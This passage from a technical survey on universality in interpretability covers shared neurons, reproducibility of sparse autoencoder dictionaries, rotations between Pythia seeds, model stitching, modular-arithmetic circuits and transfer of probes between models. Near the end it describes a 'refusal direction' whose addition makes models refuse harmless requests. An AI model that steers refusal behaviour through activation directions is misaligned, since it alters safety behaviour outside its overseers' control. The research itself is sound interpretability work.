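where the sum runs over the other four models, ρᵢⱼ is the correlation with neuron j, and ρ̃ᵢⱼ is the correlation with mixture j. If individual neurons had no special status, the mixtures would match just as well and the excess would be near zero. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

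By that standard, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (1.3%) were universal. The share was about the same in Pythia-160m, but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. These results cover too few models to show whether universal neurons become rarer as models grow. A neuron with a close match in one of the other models usually had one in all four, and the matches tended to lie at a similar depth.

Most universal neurons are easy to describe. They are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a detector for a single property. Many, mainly in the first two layers, respond to one word. Eighteen of the 26 letters of the alphabet each have a neuron that responds to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Other neurons track whether the previous token contained a comma, the token's position in the text, or whether the text is about medicine or mentions places in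 Canada.

Some neurons are easier to understand by their effects. One raises the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Another, in the last layer of GPT-2 medium, has large weights but barely changes which words are most likely. When the researchers increased its activation, the final normalization step shrank all the scores, which made the model's predictions less certain. A third kind switches an attention head off by directing its attention to the first token, which has almost nothing to copy.

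The depths at which these roles appear are more consistent across models than the individual neurons are. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that promote a coherent group of words become common after the network's midpoint, and neurons that suppress such groups outnumber them in the final layers. Massive activations likewise play the same role in every run, but the coordinate where they appear differs between runs.

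The 1% to 5% figure depends heavily on the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues admit there is no principled way to choose one. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement on GPT-2 small at three points in training, with smaller samples of text. The table gives the percentage of neurons that passed each threshold.

| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
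|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, so most of them had formed in the first quarter of training. Nandan and colleagues also report that silencing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions a great deal, while silencing all the others changed them very little. The second result is hard to believe as stated, because the others make up about 94% of the MLP neurons. Nandan and colleagues do not give the size of the control group, which may have been much smaller than that.

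Even at the loosest threshold, nearly nine in ten neurons have no close counterpart in other networks. This may be partly because neurons are the wrong unit to compare. Many respond to several unrelated things, and two networks could combine the same properties differently. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these properties, so researchers have also looked for universality among the features that autoencoders learn.

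### One model, two dictionaries

Comparing the dictionaries of two models requires knowing how far two dictionaries of the same model agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on identical activations and changed only the SAE's seed. When SAEs with about 131,000 entries were trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both dictionaries. The language model was the same, so all of the disagreement came from the SAEs. TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active entries for each input, depended more on the seed than an older type that penalises total activity. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break up the activations and not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

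Agreement also depends on dictionary size. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained pairs of SAEs with different seeds on Gemini's embedding model, which turns a text into one vector. They counted two entries as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and allowed each entry only one match.

| Entries in the dictionary | Entries with a match in the other seed | Share |
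|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share falls, but the number of reproducible entries keeps rising. (The largest SAEs also used 64 active entries per input instead of 32, so size was not the only difference.) Peng and colleagues explain this with a theory in which every activation is a sum of a few *atomic* features from a fixed list. They prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary with room for m entries recovers atom i if

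pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

Here pᵢ is how often the atom is active, T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. A larger dictionary has a smaller T(m), so it recovers rarer atoms and keeps the common ones, but entries near the limit have no such guarantee.

The theory predicts that many entries of a small dictionary should appear in every larger one. Of the 4,096 directions in a Gemini dictionary, 72.6% had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their entries. Principal component analysis, which picks the directions of greatest variation, gave at most 15% overlap on the same collections. The theory doesn't specify the size of C, so it cannot predict these percentages. The results would also be consistent with there being no fixed list of atoms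 if frequent patterns were easier to learn.

### What happens to the entries that do not come back

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 entries. For each entry, they counted how many of the other dictionaries contained a similar direction. The average entry had a match in about 75% of them, but few entries were close to that average. Many had a match in nearly every other dictionary, while a smaller group had matches in almost none.

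The stable entries were active more often than the unstable ones, on 0.44% of tokens compared with 0.18%, which agrees with the role of frequency in the theory of atomic features. Removing some stable entries made the SAE's approximation much worse, and also GPT-2's predictions when it used that approximation. Removing four times as many unstable entries did little harm. Unstable entries tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and grammatical constructions.

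Two dictionaries may differ in individual entries because they divide the same region of activation space along different axes. Suppose a model's activations vary in every direction within some plane. One SAE might cover the plane with directions at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and another with directions at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. No entry in the first has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any entry in the second, yet both describe the same plane. Two players who had to divide a square between two words faced a similar choice, since they could cut it either way.

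Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable entries of one dictionary span a smaller subspace than the stable ones, and the unstable entries of another dictionary span nearly the same subspace. However, these subspaces have an effective dimension of roughly 60% of the stream's width, so even unrelated ones would overlap a good deal. A classifier trained to recognise unstable entries by their direction in one dictionary worked about as well on another, which is stronger evidence. The researchers also built artificial data in which some of the true features lay in a low-dimensional subspace, and SAEs recovered that subspace but not the individual features.

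The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data, and they can keep changing long after the SAE reconstructs activations well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, an SAE approximated activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features matched under a strict criterion. After 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

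The overlap between SAEs trained on the same model is the baseline for comparisons between models. If two SAEs trained on one model share 30% of their entries, then a 30% overlap between SAEs trained on two different models is no evidence that the models differ.

### Dictionaries from different models

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared SAEs from models of different sizes and versions, such as Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The residual streams of these two models have different widths, so the cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other is undefined. Instead, they ran the same text through both models and paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activations correlated with it best. They then tested whether paired features had the same relations to one another,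 for example whether two directions close together in the first model had partners close together in the second.

Two scores measure how similar the feature spaces are. SVCCA finds linear combinations of coordinates in each space that correlate as strongly as possible. RSA, applied here to features instead of inputs, is much stricter. For a middle layer of each Gemma model, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the features were paired at random. RSA was only 0.195, against a random baseline of 0.0004.

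Features with related meanings were also arranged similarly across models. Between Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, the SVCCA score was 0.83 for features about emotions and 0.72 for features about countries, while shuffling the pairs within each group gave about 0.15. Between the first and second generations of Gemma, however, the score for countries was 0.39, which was not significantly above the shuffled score of 0.17.

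These baselines show that the pairing carries real information, but not how many features the models share, because Lan and colleagues dropped most of the pairs first. They removed features that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, pairs whose most activating tokens had no word in common, and cases in which several features had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of pairs, and only 7% in a comparison of two Llama models. The text samples were also small, at 10,000 to 30,000 tokens. The results support a modest form of universality that concerns geometry more than individual features. Among features that respond to the same words in both models, related features tend to have related directions.

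### A single rotation between Pythia seeds

*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, by the independent researcher Jordan McCann, makes the much stronger claim that models trained from different random seeds differ by a random rotation. The evidence comes mainly from nine Pythia-70m models, whose residual streams have 512 dimensions.

McCann trained an SAE on one Pythia seed and applied it to the others, where its explained variance was negative from the third layer on and fell as low as −2.11. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation, and negative for one that is worse. For example, if the average is zero and the true activation is (3, 0) or (−3, 0), guessing zero gives a squared error of 9. An SAE that returns (0, 3) or (0, −3) has a squared error of 18, so its explained variance is 1 − 18/9 = −1.

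Next, McCann used the Procrustes method to fit one rotation for each pair of seeds, which raised the explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99. The same procedure worked on the small transformers trained to track nested brackets.

A fitted rotation also worked between two checkpoints of a single Pythia run. An SAE from step 3,000 scored −0.86 on the final model without the rotation and 0.73 with it. The streams had rotated much less between these checkpoints than between seeds, and a coordinate's new direction had an average cosine of about 0.72 with its old one. This result covers one layer in one run, but it suggests that a tool made early in pretraining can go out of date, even though tools made on a finished base model usually still work after fine-tuning.

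### Decoder directions that match too well

One result does not fit the explanation. McCann also trained a separate SAE on each seed and compared the directions that the decoders combine to reconstruct activations. In the middle layers, at least 99% of the directions had a match in the other seed with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average similarity between a direction and its closest match was 0.91 to 0.93. McCann interprets this to mean that the decoders are similar across seeds but the encoders, which compute feature values from the activations, are not.

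Decoder directions lie in the same space as the activations, so if one seed's activations are a rotated version of another's, its decoder directions must be rotated too. A direction in 512 dimensions has a typical cosine of about 1/√512, or 0.044, with a randomly rotated one. Each dictionary had 4,096 entries, and the best match among 4,096 random candidates would have a cosine of about 0.16. Random rotation therefore cannot explain a cosine above 0.9, so either the activations are not randomly rotated between seeds, or the decoder directions reflect something other than the models.

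The most likely explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random directions and moved very little during training, though McCann does not report how they were initialised. The Pythia activations came from only 65,536 tokens (256 sequences of 256). Ghosh and colleagues used 76 times as many in their smallest run and still found few matches with their reference in the same language model, though their criterion was stricter. Just 62% of the directions matched in the last layer, which could mean that training had moved them further there. Comparing the dictionaries before training, or starting each from different values, would show whether this explanation is right.

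So the high cosines are poor evidence for shared features, and they do not refute the rotation either. The recovered reconstruction is also weaker evidence for shared features than it looks, because the SAE reconstructs noise almost as well as real activations. In the bracket-tracking model, McCann gave the SAE random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and it explained 94% to 98% of their variance, compared with 98% to 99% for activations from another seed after the rotation.

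A better test is whether an SAE's entries are active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the rotation raised the average correlation from between 0.01 and 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44. Depending on the layer, 15% to 51% of entries then had a correlation above 0.5. Noise with the right covariance could not produce this, since the tokens have to match. One rotation therefore recovers a substantial part of what the two streams have in common, but many entries still behave differently, so it is an overstatement to say that the models have the same features up to a rotation.

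### Whether the rotation is random

McCann uses two main measurements to show that the fitted rotation R is as random as a rotation can be. Its average distance from the identity matrix, which changes nothing, was 31.99, compared with about √(2 · 512) = 32 for a random rotation. The angles by which R turns different planes were also spread around the circle as expected for a random rotation (p ≈ 1.000).

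Neither measurement can rule out much. For a width of d, the distance satisfies

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

so it is exactly 32 whenever the diagonal of R adds up to zero. Take a matrix that moves every coordinate one place along and the last one to the front. Its diagonal is all zeros and its angles are perfectly even. It would pass both tests, although it is completely regular and mixes no coordinates at all. The p-value adds little, because the test assumes independent draws, and the angles of a single rotation are naturally more evenly spaced than that.

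In a third, more useful measurement, McCann searched for the reordering of coordinates closest to R and found it at a distance of 29.6. The distance would be zero if R were a pure reordering, so the runs do not simply have the same coordinates in a different order. But the method must return a rotation of all 512 dimensions, including those in which the activations hardly vary. The data barely constrain R in those dimensions, so it would probably look random there whether or not the two streams had anything in common.

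Some evidence suggests that Adam gives the residual stream a privileged basis. If a few coordinates have special roles, as in the runs of Pythia-410m with massive activations, then part of R should map those coordinates onto one another without mixing them. This would be hard to detect. If three coordinates of one run corresponded exactly to three of another, the distance to the nearest reordering would fall by only about 0.09. The angles cannot reveal the match either, because they are the same in any coordinate system. The results are therefore compatible with a stream that is mostly rotated but keeps a few special coordinates, and they do not establish that every rotation is equally likely.

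The rotation is compatible with universal neurons, because rotating the stream need not change what any neuron responds to. Still, this is one author's study of models with at most 71 million parameters, and McCann leaves open whether the result holds for models with more than 10 billion.

### Joining two networks with a fitted layer

In all of these comparisons the researcher decides what counts as a match. *Stitching* leaves the decision to the second network. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method for image classifiers in 2015. The researcher freezes both networks and trains only a small new layer between them, usually linear, to make the combined network perform the task. If a(x) is what the first network's early layers produce for an input x, and b is the function that the second network's later layers compute, the result is

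b(S a(x) + s)

where the matrix S and the vector s are the only numbers that training adjusts. In the four-point example, a stitching layer that turns the rotated points back would remove all of the reader's mistakes.

Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak revived the method in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021). Gurnee and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a linear layer could join different models with minimal loss. Unlike similarity scores, stitching shows that one network's later layers can use what another network's early layers provide. It also ignores differences that don't affect those later layers.

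The objection is that the new layer may do the work itself. Suppose the second network's later layers predict "great" when they receive some vector v, and "terrible" when they receive −v. Suppose also that a linear probe with weights w can detect sentiment in the first network, so that w · a(x) is positive for favourable reviews and negative for hostile ones. Then choose

S = v wᵀ, which sends a(x) to (w · a(x)) v

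The later layers now receive a positive multiple of v for every favourable review and a negative multiple for every hostile one. If they respond to the sign, the stitched network is right whenever the probe is. Training S on the task therefore amounts to training a probe and passing its output to the second network. The stitch could succeed even if sentiment were only weakly represented in the first network and none of that network's own components used it. Success would then show only that the two networks contain the same information.

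The layer has less room to do this on a harder task. A single direction is enough to pass on one yes-or-no answer, but predicting the next word requires many properties. Researchers can also fit S to match the second network's activations without using the task's labels, or restrict it to rotations. As a control, they can stitch in the early layers of an untrained network to measure how much the new layer achieves without learned features. McCann's rotations meet both restrictions on S, but the rotated activations went into an SAE rather than another network's later layers. A more direct test of whether the two codes differ only by a rotation would be to pass one Pythia seed's rotated activations to another seed's later layers and measure how well the combined model predicts text.

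## Same task, different algorithm

If two networks take the same steps but encode them differently, a fitted map can often translate between them. If they reach the same outputs by different steps, such a map may not exist, because one network may have discarded information that the other still holds at the same stage. Researchers have studied whether networks use the same steps mostly by examining tiny networks that do arithmetic, where they can hope to work out the entire computation.

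### Adding by rotation

Addition modulo p wraps around like the hours on a clock, where p is 12 and 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer does this for p = 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs but answered the others correctly only much later, a delay known as *grokking*.

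The network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the *frequency*. It then proceeds in four steps.

1. The embedding matrix supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these to get cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the sine of the same angle in a similar way. This rotates a by the angle of b.
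3. For every candidate answer c, the last matrix computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.
4. The network adds up these scores over several frequencies. They all peak at the right answer and tend to cancel elsewhere.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Removing these frequencies made the network perform worse than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

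### Frequencies as labels

On the clock face with k = 1, 10 lies at 300° and 3 at 90°. Their sum is 390°, or 30°, which is the position of 1. With k = 5, each number lies 150° further round than the one before, so 10 is at 60° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 150°, which is again the position of 1. Either frequency works as long as the whole network uses it, so the choice is a convention. The frequency also varies between training runs. Nanda and colleagues list the frequencies of five networks trained on addition modulo 109.

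| Run | Frequencies used, out of 54 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 7, 22, 25 |
| 2 | 8, 14, 29, 32, 41 |
| 3 | 13, 23, 39, 45 |
| 4 | 8, 13, 32, 41 |
| 5 | 29, 37, 38, 49 |

Most pairs of runs share no frequencies, but runs 2 and 4 share three. Random sets of those sizes would share that many only about once in 640 pairs, so some frequencies may be more likely than others.

This convention differs from a rotated residual stream because a linear map may not recover one network's embedding from the other's. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over all p numbers, so if two embeddings share no frequencies, a linear map from one to the other explains none of the variance, and their CKA is exactly 0. The two networks may still follow the same four steps.

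Renaming the numbers sometimes undoes the difference. Multiplying every number on the clock by 5 turns frequency 1 into frequency 5 and leaves addition intact, since 10 + 3 = 1 becomes 2 + 3 = 5. This renaming is a symmetry of the task, like permuting the colours in Hanabi. But it multiplies all of a network's frequencies by the same factor. For p = 113 there are about 3.8 million sets of five frequencies, and renaming can turn any one set into at most 56 of them. Most pairs of five-frequency networks therefore differ in a way that neither a linear map nor a renaming can undo.

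He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trace each neuron's final frequency to its starting weights. Each neuron begins with a little of every frequency. For a simplified network, they prove that the frequency with the greatest initial strength and best-aligned phases grows exponentially faster than the others and comes to dominate the neuron. With 512 neurons and p = 23, all 11 frequencies were dominant in some neurons, so at that width chance determines only which neuron gets which frequency. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same even spread in a broader family of addition tasks. Networks with trainable embeddings or more than one hidden layer use far fewer frequencies, so the choice of frequencies matters for the whole network.

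### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the *Clock* and described an alternative. They trained a second transformer with constant attention weights. Constant attention can add the two embeddings but can't multiply them, so this network couldn't use step 2.

It uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle instead:

½(E_a + E_b) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

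where E_a and E_b are the positions of the two numbers. On the clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies 15° round from 0, at a distance of 0.26 from the centre. The midpoint of 0 and 1 lies in the same direction at a distance of 0.97, and that of 6 and 7 lies directly opposite. All pairs that sum to 1 have midpoints on this line, and every other answer has its own line. The lines cut the disc into slices, so Zhong and colleagues called the method the *Pizza*.

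To read the answer, the network must double the angle, so that 15° and 195° both become 30°. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value as max(0, z) + max(0, −z). The score for answer c is then roughly

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza's score equals the Clock's score times a factor that shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle, reaching zero when they are opposite. In addition modulo 12, for example, 1 and 7 are opposite, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. No function could turn these midpoints into the Clock's vectors, so the two methods differ in more than how they encode the answer.

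Using several frequencies reduces the problem, since numbers opposite each other on one circle may be close on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, the Pizza network reached 91.4% and the Clock network reached 100%.

Researchers mixed learned and constant attention in varying proportions to find out what determines which method a network uses. Networks with mostly constant attention used the Pizza method, and those with mostly learned attention used the Clock method. Wider networks switched to the Clock method at a higher share of learned attention, probably because width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. The choice of method depends mainly on the architecture, while the choice of frequencies depends on the seed.

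Clock and Pizza also leave many networks unexplained. Among the transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the study did not decode.

### Looking for one description that fits every network

*On the geometry and topology of representations* argues that Clock and Pizza networks are much more alike than this suggests. Before its ReLU, a first-layer neuron in these networks computes roughly cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ). The paper proves that if φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the neurons of one frequency jointly represent the Pizza's disc. If φ and ψ vary independently, the neurons represent a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in four dimensions. Neither case can produce the Clock's circle.

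Across hundreds of trained networks, those with learned attention had nearly equal phases, as did those with constant attention. Two dimensions captured over 99% of the variance for a frequency, even in a Clock network published by Zhong and colleagues. Only networks that received the two numbers in separate slots formed the torus, and the disc is a linear projection of it. Networks that share the disc can still differ in their outputs. In the two networks that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely, the Pizza's score for the correct answer depended strongly on the distance between the inputs, while the Clock's depended on it only weakly.

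*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes all these networks more abstractly, as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, if a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the candidates, and only 10 fits both. A prime modulus p has no such factors, but a neuron can still respond to a group of neighbouring numbers on its circle. Each frequency then narrows the answer to a neighbourhood, and several frequencies together identify it.

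They also derive how many frequencies this takes. If a network picks m frequencies at random and adds up their cosines, the right answer beats every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a modulus of p = 113, four frequencies give the correct answer at least an even chance of leading by one tenth of the top score. Nanda and colleagues found three to five frequencies. For a modulus of one million, twelve would be enough to give the same chance.

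The method also appears outside the usual transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in a model that generates images. Multiplication seemed to be an exception, because an earlier study had found all frequencies in use and no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. For example, 2 · 6 = 5 because 2, 6 and 5 are the second, third and fifth powers of 3. A network can therefore multiply by adding exponents on a circle, but the pattern is visible only when the numbers are ordered by exponent.

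Networks that learn the same algorithm can use different numbers of neurons to carry it out. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 with different learning rules, and every rule that led to grokking produced the same rotation method. Standard training with Adam concentrated this method in the equivalent of 154 of the first hidden layer's 256 neurons. When the researchers gave every neuron's gradient the same size, the figure rose to 254, but test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. The seed had little effect on these figures. The spread-out networks were more robust to the loss of neurons, while the concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast when trained further.

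### Combining permutations

There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and applying any two in a row gives another of the 120. Such a system is called a *group*, and addition modulo p is another example. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine pairs of elements from each of seven groups.

They proposed that the network uses a method that generalises the rotations. A *representation* ρ assigns a matrix to each group element so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). In their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹, which is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so each frequency corresponds to a representation.

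Every network Chughtai and colleagues examined fitted this account, but networks trained from different seeds used different representations. The 120 permutations have six representations besides the trivial one, and a network can use any suitable combination. Across 50 seeds, most networks learned two. The most common were the sign representation, which tracks whether a permutation is even or odd, and the four-dimensional standard representation. Three others appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. The researchers saw this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality, because the networks all drew on the same family of solutions but differed in which ones they learned.

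Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up but disagreed about the algorithm. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the simple case of the permutation's sign. In their account, a typical neuron tests a single fact, such as whether the combined permutation moves item 1 to place 5. One permutation moves item 1 to some intermediate place, and the other moves some intermediate place to place 5. The combined permutation moves item 1 to place 5 exactly when these two intermediate places are the same. The first permutation contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron's input, depending on its intermediate place, and the second contributes the negative of the number for its own. The two contributions therefore cancel when the places match. Twenty-five such facts identify any permutation. The permutations that share a fact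 form a *coset*, which gave the account its name.

If the neuron only has to detect whether its inputs cancel, the sign of their sum should not matter. Stander and colleagues replaced the ReLU, which discards negative values, with an absolute value. Average loss over 128 networks fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly but leave out how the neurons work together. They propose that a representation permutes a small set of vectors, and that the network has a neuron for every pair of vectors in the set. They tested each explanation by turning it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy without trying every input. Across 100 networks, the coset explanation never guaranteed more than 0%, while theirs guaranteed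 at least 95% for 45 networks but nothing for about half. They also repeated the interventions by Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the effects were in the same direction. The success of those interventions is therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, though the 0% guarantees are also weak evidence against it, because the program may have set the minimum too low.

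The new account also explains some of the variation between seeds. The standard representation needs at least 25 neurons, whereas another of the same dimension, which networks learn less often, needs 100. Across all the representations, the smaller the minimum set of vectors a representation needs, the more often networks learn it. The size of this set therefore makes some representations more likely but doesn't determine which one a network learns from a given seed. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the exact probabilities, and how they depend on width and weight decay, as an open problem.

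The evidence for universality looks different at each level of description.

| Level of description | Agreement between networks |
|---|---|
| Frequencies or representations used | Varies with the seed, unless the network is wide enough to use them all |
| Number of neurons involved | Varies with the learning rule, but little with the seed |
| Shape of the first layer's activations | The same disc in Clock and Pizza networks, a torus when the inputs have separate slots |
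| General method | Recurs across the networks that researchers have decoded |

The verdict on universality moved from "against" in 2023 to "for" in 2025 partly because the later descriptions are more abstract. The template by McCracken and colleagues calls for a few random frequencies without specifying which, so it covers networks that use different ones. Researchers can use it to decide what to look for in a new network, but they still have to find the frequencies by examining that network. The many non-circular networks, along with the half for which Wu and colleagues had no guarantee, could still turn out to work differently.

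### Language models: the same job in different heads

The clearest recurring mechanism in language models is the induction head, which continues repeated text. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported that transformers of widely varying sizes, if they have at least two layers, develop these heads abruptly early in training. Researchers still have to find where the heads are in each network.

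*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked whole circuits in the Pythia models, including the one that completes "John gave a drink to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. Individual attention heads joined or left this circuit during training, but the circuit kept carrying out the same steps. Larger models used more components for a task and changed them less. Some circuits, however, changed components considerably even late in training. The study concludes that a circuit found in a small model can be informative about a larger one. But Pythia models of different sizes were trained on the same texts in the same order, so the study does not show whether circuits would be as consistent across models trained on different data.

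*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four small transformers trained from different seeds. It mapped tokens by how they affect each attention head, and the four maps had the same large-scale layout. This suggests that the models divided the work of prediction in broadly similar ways, but it is weaker evidence than a matching circuit would be, because such maps reduce many dimensions to a few.

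### Different circuits from a single model

Some of the apparent movement between heads may come from the methods that find circuits. Edge attribution patching, a common family of methods, estimates how much each connection between components matters for a set of prompts, averages the estimates, and keeps the highest-scoring connections. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that the resulting circuits are unstable even within a single fixed model. Better estimates would not fully solve this, because in GPT-2 small the importance of a connection varied from prompt to prompt even when the researchers measured it exactly. However, their stability scores counted all connections equally, so changes among minor connections could hide a stable core.

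The circuits are still more stable than random ones. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied defensible choices in the analysis, such as how to disable a component and which prompts to use. At a fixed size, the circuits scored 0.27 on its measure of instability, compared with 0.42 for random circuits.

Part of the variation in discovered circuits reflects real differences in what the model computes. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) separates the effect of drawing new prompts of the same kind from the effect of rewording them. A better estimation method greatly reduced the variation from new prompts, but the variation from rewording remained because differently worded prompts tend to activate different circuits in the same model. One model can therefore have several circuits for what a researcher regards as a single task. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees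 that a circuit will stay the same despite changes to the examples that define the behaviour.

Comparing circuits from two models therefore requires a baseline from repeated searches on one model, as comparing SAE dictionaries does.

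## Carrying interpretability findings from one model to another

A direction or a probe is a single vector, so it is much simpler than a circuit. A researcher who has found one in a model can try to translate it into another model's representation space instead of repeating the search. This requires a map between the models, like the layer that joins two networks in stitching. Experimental results from 2025 and 2026 range from complete success to no better than random directions, and much of the difference seems to come from the prompts used to fit the map.

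### How a map carries a tool

To fit a map, the researcher runs both models on the same prompts and records one residual stream vector per prompt from each. Each prompt gives a vector x in the source model and a vector y in the target model. Linear regression then finds the matrix M and offset b that bring Mx + b as close as possible to y over all the prompts. The prompts need no labels, and the two streams can have different widths.

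A steering direction δ is a difference between activations, so the offset cancels and the translated direction is Mδ. Translating a probe w requires a second map N, from target activations to source activations, because the probe scores only source activations. Apart from a constant, the score for a target activation y is w · (Ny) = (Nᵀw) · y, so the translated probe is Nᵀw.

The two rules give the same vector if the map is a rotation, but not in general. In the stretched version of the four-point network, the second neuron's values were four times the original values. The vector (1, 1) becomes (1, 4) as a steering direction but (1, ¼) as a probe, because the probe has to undo the stretching to produce the same scores. The cosine similarity between these vectors is only 0.47.

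The researcher then compares the carried tool with the *native tool*, which comes from labelled data on the target itself. If E is the effect of a tool and E₀ is the result without one, the *recovery* is

R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀)

A second comparison uses random directions of the same length, because a large enough push in any direction changes what a model does. A stricter control sends a random direction from the source model through the same map, which shows how much of the effect comes from the map alone.

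### Eleven models and three tools

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) applied this procedure to 11 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families. The models range from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and form 110 ordered pairs of source and target.

Armstrong and colleagues transferred three tools between models, each computed as a difference between averages. The refusal direction is the average activation on 128 harmful instructions minus the average on 128 harmless ones. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and they measured the effect by the share refused. They computed the correctness direction from right and wrong answers to 50 multiple-choice questions, and used it to pick the candidate answer that lies furthest along it. They tested this direction on ARC, a set of school science questions,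 and on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The third tool is a sentiment probe built from 100 film reviews.

They fitted several maps for each pair. One used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains, and another used only arithmetic word problems. A third used the ordinary questions plus unlabelled prompts from the tool's own domain, which were 512 instructions for refusal, the candidate answers to 200 questions from each test for correctness, and 256 reviews for sentiment. The table gives average recovery for refusal and correctness. For sentiment it gives the probe's accuracy, where chance is 50% and the native probes averaged 89.5%.

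| Prompts used to fit the map | Induced refusal | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
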